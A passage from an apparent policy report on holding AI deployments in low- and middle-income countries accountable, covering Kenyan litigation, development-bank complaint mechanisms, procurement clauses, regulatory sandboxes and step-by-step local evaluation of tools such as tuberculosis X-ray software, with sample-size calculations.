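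*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026. The hearing was about whether the petitioners could add new evidence, nearly four years after they filed their claim.

The other two cases concern the working conditions and dismissals of the moderators in Nairobi. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias explains that a labour court allowed one of them to proceed partly because Meta offered its products and earned advertising revenue in Kenya. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both continue. Nothias argues that Meta contested jurisdiction largely to stall, and quotes the workers' lawyer accusing the company of "buying time" during a failed mediation. A company is entitled to dispute jurisdiction, but the delay harms an injured person far more than it harms Meta.

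An AI company that supplied a charity over the internet and had no office, contractor or revenue in Kenya would have a weaker link to the country than Meta did. Even if the family in the invented case won the argument about jurisdiction, they could struggle to collect damages. American state courts will often enforce a foreign award of damages, but the statutes they usually apply do not cover a foreign order to change a product.

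### Suing the host government

Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. A government with an interest in a project may not supervise it reliably, but citizens can sometimes take the government to court.

Kenyan groups did so successfully in late 2026. On 26 November the High Court found that the health minister had violated constitutional requirements in setting up an American-backed Ebola quarantine facility at an air base, according to *High Court Halts U.S.-Backed Ebola Facility* (2026), a notice from the Kenyan health-rights organisation KELIN. On 8 December another judge struck down a health cooperation agreement with the United States and a related data-sharing agreement. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) explains that the government's process for reaching both agreements breached Article 10 of the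 constitution, which sets out national values such as public participation and transparency.

Neither case was about AI, but opponents could use similar arguments against a secret agreement that gave a foreign developer access to clinics or their records. They would need lawyers and a group willing to bring the petition. A successful petition may end a useful service as well as a harmful one, and an appeal court can suspend the ruling, as happened with Kenya's health insurance law.

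### Complaints to development banks

Funders are hard to sue because they usually have no direct dealings with the people a project affects. Development banks have set up complaint bodies partly for this reason. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, handles complaints about projects that the bank finances through governments. Two or more people can complain if they believe the bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. If the bank's board approves an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government can first try to settle the dispute. If they don't reach a settlement, the panel investigates and the bank's managers propose remedies.

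The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for investing in private companies, has a separate Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). Anyone who believes an IFC project has harmed or may harm them can complain to the CAO. The two sides can try mediation. If they don't, or if it fails, the CAO may investigate whether the IFC followed its own standards. The IFC then writes an action plan, and the CAO monitors it. Neither body can order compensation or shut down a project.

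Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools, is one example. Its teachers read out lessons that head office had written and sent to their tablets. The IFC began investing in the company in 2014. A randomised study led by the economist Michael Kremer found that Bridge's primary pupils in Kenya gained the equivalent of almost an extra year of schooling over two years.

In 2018 a Kenyan human rights group complained to the CAO on behalf of parents and teachers about issues including safety and working conditions. While looking into the complaint, CAO staff heard allegations that teachers had sexually abused pupils, and the CAO opened a separate investigation. The IFC sold its stake in March 2022. The CAO's findings, which became public two years later, were that the IFC had failed to assess and monitor the risk of child sexual abuse. The World Bank's president apologised,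 and the IFC agreed to a programme of support for survivors. Campaigners objected that the programme did not guarantee survivors direct compensation.

The complaint process revealed a danger that the investor's own supervision had missed and that comparing test scores would not have detected. But almost six years passed between the first complaint and the published findings. By then the IFC had given up its influence as a shareholder, and a complaint is more useful while the funder can still withhold money.

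Suing the bank instead rarely works. Indian villagers sued the IFC over a power plant, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the IFC is not completely immune from lawsuits. Lower courts later dismissed the villagers' claim because the conduct at issue had mostly taken place in India.

Private foundations generally have no comparable complaint body. In the invented case, the child's parents could write to the foundation, but the foundation would be judging a complaint against its own project. Several foundations could share the cost of an independent office to handle complaints about all the AI projects they fund.

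### Clauses that close the gaps

Contracts can add protections before a parliament passes a law. Coppi argues that aid agencies still buy software largely on price, as if it were a fixed product, even though suppliers keep changing it. He urges agencies to assume that any outside digital system may contain AI, especially if it is proprietary and nobody can audit it. He also wants them to manage the risks for as long as they use the system, with legal, security and data protection staff involved as well as the purchasing department.

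Coppi thinks agencies can best reduce risk by developing their own open-source systems with trusted outside providers, but concedes that most won't be able to afford this soon. Shared hosting is a cheaper option, which the UN's computing centre now offers to UN agencies, along with a place to test AI tools safely. Smaller charities often depend on free licences, which give them little bargaining power.

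The following clauses put the idea of continuous control into practice. The time limits are illustrations:

| Clause | What it would require | The gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Charity and supplier report serious harm to the ministry within 24 hours | Authorities cannot act on harm they never hear about |
| Notice of model changes | Supplier gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version running while the charity tests the new one | Tests before launch do not cover later versions, as with the Tessa chatbot |
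| Data ownership | A local public body controls the data, and the supplier trains on it only with written permission | Deleting data later does not undo what a model has learned |
| Independent audit | An auditor whom the supplier did not choose tests the system and publishes the results | A device regulator may have no power over the product |
| Compensation | Insurance pays for injuries without proof of fault | A lawsuit abroad can take years |
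| Appeal | A named official can overrule the system, and people keep the service while they wait | An automated appeal may repeat the mistake |
| Exit plan | The ministry receives the records, a way to keep the service running and money for six months | Patients lose care if the company fails, as Babylon did |

The compensation clause has to override the supplier's usual limits on liability. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Running AI Consult's model for all of Penda's visits costs about $16,000 a year, so such a cap would leave about that much to compensate all injured patients. If the supplier provided the model free, the cap could be close to zero.

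Patients are also not parties to the contract. In Kenya, as in other countries whose law derives from England's, outsiders generally cannot enforce a contract. The contract should therefore expressly give patients the right to claim on the insurance. It should also be public, as Utah's agreement with Nolla is, so that patients know they have this right.

A small charity cannot rewrite a large AI company's standard terms, but a major funder can negotiate them once for all its grantees. The funder can also hold back part of each grant until the audit is public. But an audit that finds problems embarrasses the funder too, which is a reason to give the ministry its own right to enforce the clauses.

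### When a sandbox becomes arbitrage

A regulatory sandbox can formalise the kind of temporary exemption that Utah gave Nolla. The regulator suspends or adapts a rule for a limited number of users, watches the results, and then decides whether to license the product, change the rule or end the test. A country with little expertise in AI can learn a lot this way.

Who can be held to account for a test depends largely on which rules the regulator relaxes. In sandboxes under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but must still pay for damage to others. The authorities can suspend a test if they find significant risks that the company cannot reduce.

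Suppose instead that an investment ministry admits a foreign tutoring company, exempts it from data protection rules for two years, sets no limit on the number of pupils and keeps the terms secret. The company reports its own results and can use what pupils type to improve the tutor it sells at home. If the tutor teaches badly, the harm falls on the pupils. This arrangement meets all three conditions of arbitrage, this time with official approval. The exemption may even make a lawsuit harder, because the company can say it followed the government's rules.

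A ministry whose main task is to attract investment has less reason to stop a test that is going badly. Kenya's bill would have reduced this risk by having one authority set standards and run the sandboxes, while the AI commissioner investigated complaints and enforced the law.

### Do strict rules drive useful projects away?

The Senate committee feared that Kenya's bill would push local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds this concern reasonable, because many Kenyan AI firms are start-ups with thin margins that adapt free software for farming, health, lending or education. The bill's fixed fine of up to 5 million shillings could close such a firm, though the bill also allowed for fines based on turnover. If heavy rules drove out local start-ups, more of the market would be left to the foreign companies that critics of arbitrage worry about most.

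Large companies may be less ready to leave than they suggest. In 2025 Meta warned that Nigeria's demands might force it to shut down Facebook and Instagram there, but it was still operating there when it lost the Lagos privacy case more than a year later. But Nigeria has tens of millions of Facebook users, and a health pilot that earns nothing would be much easier to withdraw.

A government can make withdrawal less likely by separating cheap duties from expensive ones. Reporting a serious injury, giving notice of a new model and agreeing who owns the data cost little, so the government can expect even a small pilot to do them. Audits and insurance cost more, and the government can scale them to the danger and the number of users. A reading tutor in three schools might need only a short check by local teachers, while a system that recommends drug doses in 1,000 clinics needs a full audit and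 enough insurance to pay injured patients. Funders can cover these costs for local start-ups. If no insurer will cover a medical chatbot at a price the project can afford, the developer could begin with a less dangerous task, as Nolla did with acne.

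## How to evaluate a system locally, step by step

A funder whose grant requires an audit still has to decide what the auditor should test and which results should stop the project. A sensible order starts with tests that cannot hurt anyone and exposes more people only after each test has gone well. The stopping rules below are examples, and a project would write its own before it begins.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who decides whether to go on | Example of a stopping rule |
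|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define use and harms | Who will use the system, and how could it hurt them? | Interviews with staff and patients; a written list of harms | The clinic or ministry, with patients' representatives | Nobody has the job of acting on the output |
| Test on local data | Is it right about local cases? | Stored images or questions with known answers | An evaluator whom the developer did not choose | Accuracy is below the agreed minimum for any main group |
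| Run silently | Does it work with ordinary equipment and workloads? | Outputs that staff do not see, compared with normal practice | The evaluator and clinic managers | The system fails to give an answer in more than 10% of cases |
| Supervised use | How do staff and patients respond to it? | A clinician's check of every output before it affects care | An independent safety committee | Three harmful outputs in the first 100 |
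| Outcome trial | Are people better off with it than without it? | Results for similar people with and without the system | The safety committee, then the ministry | Clearly more deaths or serious injuries with the system |
| Monitoring | Does it keep working? | Incident reports and regular samples, divided by group | A regulator or ministry that can switch it off | Any serious injury returns the system to supervised use |

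Local people often know of harms that an engineer would miss. Nurses asked about a chatbot for pregnant women might worry most that it will miss a warning sign such as heavy bleeding. Patients might worry that their husbands will read the messages, a danger that no accuracy test would reveal.

A silent run raises an ethical problem, because the system may spot a dangerous illness that staff have missed. The plan should name a clinician outside the clinic who reviews serious disagreements every day and can alert staff. In supervised use, reviewers may stop reading carefully. An evaluator can add a few deliberate errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, and remove any they miss before a patient sees them.

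The people who gain from a launch should not be the only ones deciding whether it happens, and an evaluator who finds a serious fault should be able to delay it.

### How many cases are enough

Testing too few cases can make a poor system look good. Suppose that a ministry expects a system to have a sensitivity of about 90%, meaning that it flags nine in ten people who have the disease. The number of sick people the ministry needs for its test depends on the margin of error it will accept:

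**People with the disease = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²**

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a margin of five percentage points, the result is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 people. Only people with the disease count towards this number, so where 2% have it, the ministry must screen about 6,950 people.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit for tuberculosis programmes, gives almost the same figure, 138, and assumes that each laboratory test costs $13. Those numbers imply the following costs for the tests alone:

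| Source of cases | Share with tuberculosis | People needed | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records, half from people with the disease | 50% | 276 | At most $3,600 |
| Clinic patients who may have tuberculosis | 20% | 690 | $9,000 |
| Community screening | 2% | 6,900 | $90,000 |
| Community screening where the disease is rarer | 0.5% | 27,600 | $359,000 |

Existing records are by far the cheapest source, but patients already diagnosed at a clinic tend to be sicker than people with tuberculosis who feel well. A system can therefore perform better on these records than it would in door-to-door screening. A separate estimate for one group, such as people with HIV, requires another 138 cases from that group.

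Rare harms require a different calculation. If reviewers check 300 pieces of advice and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful advice could still be near 1%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a programme with 30,000 consultations a day, that would mean 300 harmful answers daily. As a rule of thumb, after n cases with no harmful advice, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 such cases.

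A committee can also use probability to choose a stopping rule. Suppose it will tolerate harmful advice in 1% of cases. If it pauses the project at the third harmful output in the first 100, it has about an 8% chance of pausing a system with exactly that rate, and about a 99% chance of pausing one with a rate of 7.8%, which doctors later found in the early version of AI Consult. Pausing at the first harmful output would be too strict, because it would stop a system with the 1% rate 63% of the time.

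Outcome trials need the most people. Suppose that treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and the ministry hopes that the system will cut this to 1.5%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed is:

**Patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.015, so each group needs about 10,800 patients, or about 21,600 in total. The AI Consult trial had fewer than 10,000 patients in total, less than half the number needed.

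Even this is too few if the trial assigns clinicians to use the system or not, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The total must be multiplied by 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × the correlation between those patients. With 100 patients per clinician and an invented correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, and each group needs about 21,500 patients. Trials that use process measures need far fewer patients. For example, detecting a fall in antibiotic prescriptions from 70% to 60% takes about 350 per group before this adjustment.

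### Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Local evaluation is unusually well developed for software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. X-rays can show the disease before a person feels ill, but many of the worst-affected countries have few radiologists to read them. People whose X-rays score above the software's threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test. A false alarm wastes a test, while a person the software misses may go on infecting others.

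WHO (2021) conditionally recommended that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. According to its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, WHO had evidence on three products but could not combine their results into one estimate. WHO (2025) kept the conditional recommendation in a guideline on tuberculosis and related illnesses.

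In June 2025, WHO also approved six products after an independent assessment by FIND, a Geneva organisation that works on diagnostic tests. According to the announcement in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), people who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before treatment. WHO's long-standing target for tests used to decide which patients need a laboratory test is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In August 2025, WHO (2025) issued new targets for all types of screening tests.

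An approved product can still perform differently from place to place. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The team ran the software on a server belonging to the Stop TB Partnership, an international body. The developers saw none of the images, so they could not adjust their products to them.

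The comparison measured the chance that each product would give a person with tuberculosis a higher score than a person without it. That chance was nearly 90% for the two best products, Lunit and Nexus, and below 80% for three others. The products generally did worst with older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, an earlier comparison, found that the X-ray equipment also affected some products' results.

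The same score can mean different things on different products. In South Africa, the median score among people with tuberculosis was 0.90 on Lunit's software but 0.46 on another product, ChestEye. At the threshold of 0.5 that some manufacturers recommend, ChestEye would have missed more than half of the people with tuberculosis, even though it was fairly good at ranking them above people without the disease.

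### Setting the threshold in Manila

WHO's toolkit describes a full study in which everyone gets both an X-ray and a laboratory test. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* also covers lighter approaches, including one called "set and forget". Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, developed a method between these extremes in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila.

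*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) explains how a team chose a referral threshold for CAD4TB, a Dutch software product. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for a laboratory test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and found that a threshold of about 27 would give the same referral rate. They started at 25 to catch more cases.

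The team screened up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could test only 30 of them. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5% of people, which was too many for the laboratory, so the team raised the referral threshold to 28. Eight months later they looked at people who had scored between 28 and 31 and found tuberculosis in only seven of 473 samples, so they raised the threshold to 32.

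| Threshold | Laboratory tests | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 |
| 60, the manufacturer's recommendation | 639 | 252 |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or about a quarter. At $13 a test, lowering the threshold from 60 to 32 costs about $190 for each extra case found, while lowering it from 32 to 28 costs about $750. A programme with spare laboratory capacity might reasonably pay the higher price.

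The method is quick and uses X-rays that a programme already has, but it cannot show how many people below the threshold had tuberculosis, because most of them never had a laboratory test. The 340 cases include only people whom the software scored at 28 or above. A programme could estimate how many cases were missed by testing a random sample of people with low scores. WHO's toolkit also mentions having a human reader check a share, such as 10%, of the X-rays that the software reads as normal.

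Staff in Manila became less confident in the software when they disagreed with its reading of an X-ray. Their confidence grew as they saw results from their own patients and learned that the team could adjust the threshold.

The other stages are simpler here than for an LLM that gives medical advice. Because a laboratory test confirms the disease before treatment, the software's accuracy is a better guide to how much patients benefit. A programme still has to check that people with a positive test start treatment.

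As of late 2026, a programme can start from WHO's list of approved products but still has to set its own threshold. WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with laboratory tests and human readings.

### What to retest after an update

An update can invalidate earlier results even if it improves the software. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Lunit's product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. With a threshold of 0.217, the older version caught 90% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 46% of those without it. The newer version was slightly better at ranking people with tuberculosis above those without it, but it tended to give higher scores, so the same threshold cleared only 23% of people without the disease.

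A programme that installed the update and kept its threshold would have found 17 more cases in this group but needed 570 more laboratory tests, an increase of 36%. Raising the threshold to 0.480 roughly restored the old balance between cases found and tests needed. If the scores had fallen instead, the programme would have missed more cases, and laboratory staff would have seen only a drop in the number of tests.

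Refusing every update would also be a mistake. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) found that new versions of two other products were significantly better than the old ones. The best protection against a bad update is for the evaluator to keep a set of local cases with known answers secret from developers, and to test each new version on them before switching.

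An LLM has no single threshold to reset, so evaluators have to compare its answers with those of the old version. How much they need to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New version of an image-reading program | The library of local images; reset the threshold; a short silent run |
| New LLM, or new instructions for the same one | Saved questions in every language, including all that once led to harmful answers; then supervised use |
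| New camera or X-ray machine | Fresh images from that machine |
| New district, language or age group | Local data for that group; then supervised use |
| New task, such as prescribing instead of summarising notes | Every stage |
| New screen layout only | A check that the outputs are the same and that staff can still find them |

Nobody can run a new outcome trial after every update. An earlier trial is still useful evidence about that kind of tool, and the quicker tests can show whether the new version is at least as good as the version in the trial.

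### Who pays for evaluation

Public money paid for much of the tuberculosis work. Canada's government funded the South African comparison, and the Netherlands, Russia and USAID supported WHO's toolkit.

Most other systems get much less scrutiny. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial sister organisation sells AI audits and would gain from rules that required more of them. Their count also leaves out clinical studies such as the X-ray comparisons, so it understates how much testing takes place in health.

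A Latin American system scores 3.9 million children to help officials find those who need protection. Its headline accuracy score of 0.94 measured how well it ranked all children, most of whom were never at risk, since only about three in 1,000 are separated from their families. At the threshold for alerting officials, the system missed 27% of the children who were separated. It flags the top 5% of children, so these figures imply that only about one in 23 flagged children was separated.

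The developers had chosen to predict separation because it was the easiest event to predict, although many children suffer serious abuse without being separated. They had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system still scored them. Eticas delivered its audit in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

The Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. In records from one hospital, warnings about patients aged 18 to 39 were right 68% of the time for men and 39% for women. The system was also disproportionately likely to miss young women who later died. Eticas recommended that the hospital warn its staff and recalibrate the system.

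Eticas also carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The advice for a tool that estimates Ugandan coffee harvests from photographs included balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymizing farmers' records before any release. Such changes are easy to make early in a project.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that money is the main shortage, and that skilled evaluators will appear once somebody pays them. They describe their own work as inexpensive but give no prices. To their knowledge, no major funder of AI in development makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want grants to require an evaluation proportionate to the system's power over people, and to pay for it from the deployment budget. Evaluators would examine both the model and its effects on people, and funders would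 include AI risks in their normal checks. Before anyone knew the results, contracts would guarantee their publication. The money would go towards tests that work with any company's model.

Their argument about money is persuasive, but their evidence shows that money is not enough. The funder of the child-welfare system prompted the audit, but the findings stayed secret for six years. Kenya's health authority hired IDinsight, then went ahead despite its report. A grant must also specify who publishes the results and who can stop the launch.

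### Who controls the test

An evaluator with funding can still depend on the company whose product it tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) presents a framework that distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models that the test requires. The paper applies the framework to 12 African projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes.

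In a July 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

Only two of the African projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a grant for its speech recognition research, which needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. SAfriSenti, a South African language project, used university equipment and had no outside funding, but depended on volunteers. Researchers in Barcelona led the fetal ultrasound study in five African countries, and it ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the cost of hardware doesn't explain why the African hospitals were left out of the design and analysis.

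Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence partly includes control over resources, which makes a link between the two unsurprising. Kenya may also have chosen its role, and Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either. More practically, they found that all 12 African projects relied on grants, credits or other support that would run out. Such support can pay for one good test but not years of monitoring.

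They recommend that every partner in a joint exercise lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models for several years. Partners should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. On this view, more money on the existing terms would not change who has control.

Free access from a developer creates a similar problem. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes, which includes credits for Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the partnership's ambition but warn that many projects may come to depend on one company's model and on that company's own tests. A funder could reduce this risk by paying a local evaluator directly for several years. The developer would have to provide access to the model, but could not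 veto the findings or withdraw access after a bad result.

### Shared testing centres and small projects

Several countries could share a testing centre that keeps X-rays, voice recordings and medical questions from the region and tests new products on them. If ten tuberculosis programmes with similar populations split the $90,000 for laboratory tests, each would pay $9,000. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put dedicated funding for AI in development at $350–600 million a year, so 1% of it would give such centres $3.5–6 million a year.

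Parts of this arrangement already exist. FIND tested products for WHO, and the Stop TB Partnership's server kept test images away from developers. In Thailand, the health ministry's tuberculosis division applied for an assessment of CAD4TB, and the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2026) published the report. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) describes a planned dashboard for monitoring AI in health systems, mainly in Africa. The dashboard is part of a programme the institute runs with Microsoft and a UN agency, so governments should ask who will control the data.

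A regional centre cannot find out that one clinic loses power every afternoon or that its laboratory can handle only 30 samples a day, so each site still needs a silent run and its own threshold. A centre that charges developers for tests could come to depend on their fees, so the fees should go into a common fund that pays the centre the same amount whether a product passes or fails.

Small projects often object that they cannot afford all these steps. They are right about outcome trials, since no start-up can enrol 43,000 patients. A ministry or large funder should pay for one trial of each important type of tool. Small projects can then show that their own product performs as well as the trialled one on the same local cases.

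The earlier stages are much cheaper. In the Rwandan study of LLMs, researchers paid clinicians about $4–5 for each answer they wrote. If reviewing an AI answer cost $5, two clinicians could check 300 answers for $3,000, and one could check the first 500 live answers for $2,500. WHO's toolkit allows $1,000 for an ethics application, which brings the total to $6,500, excluding the evaluator's wages. A project with $100,000 can afford that, but it would take about a third of a $20,000 budget.

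In the second case, the funder can pay for the tests separately so the team does not have to choose between checking the product and building it.
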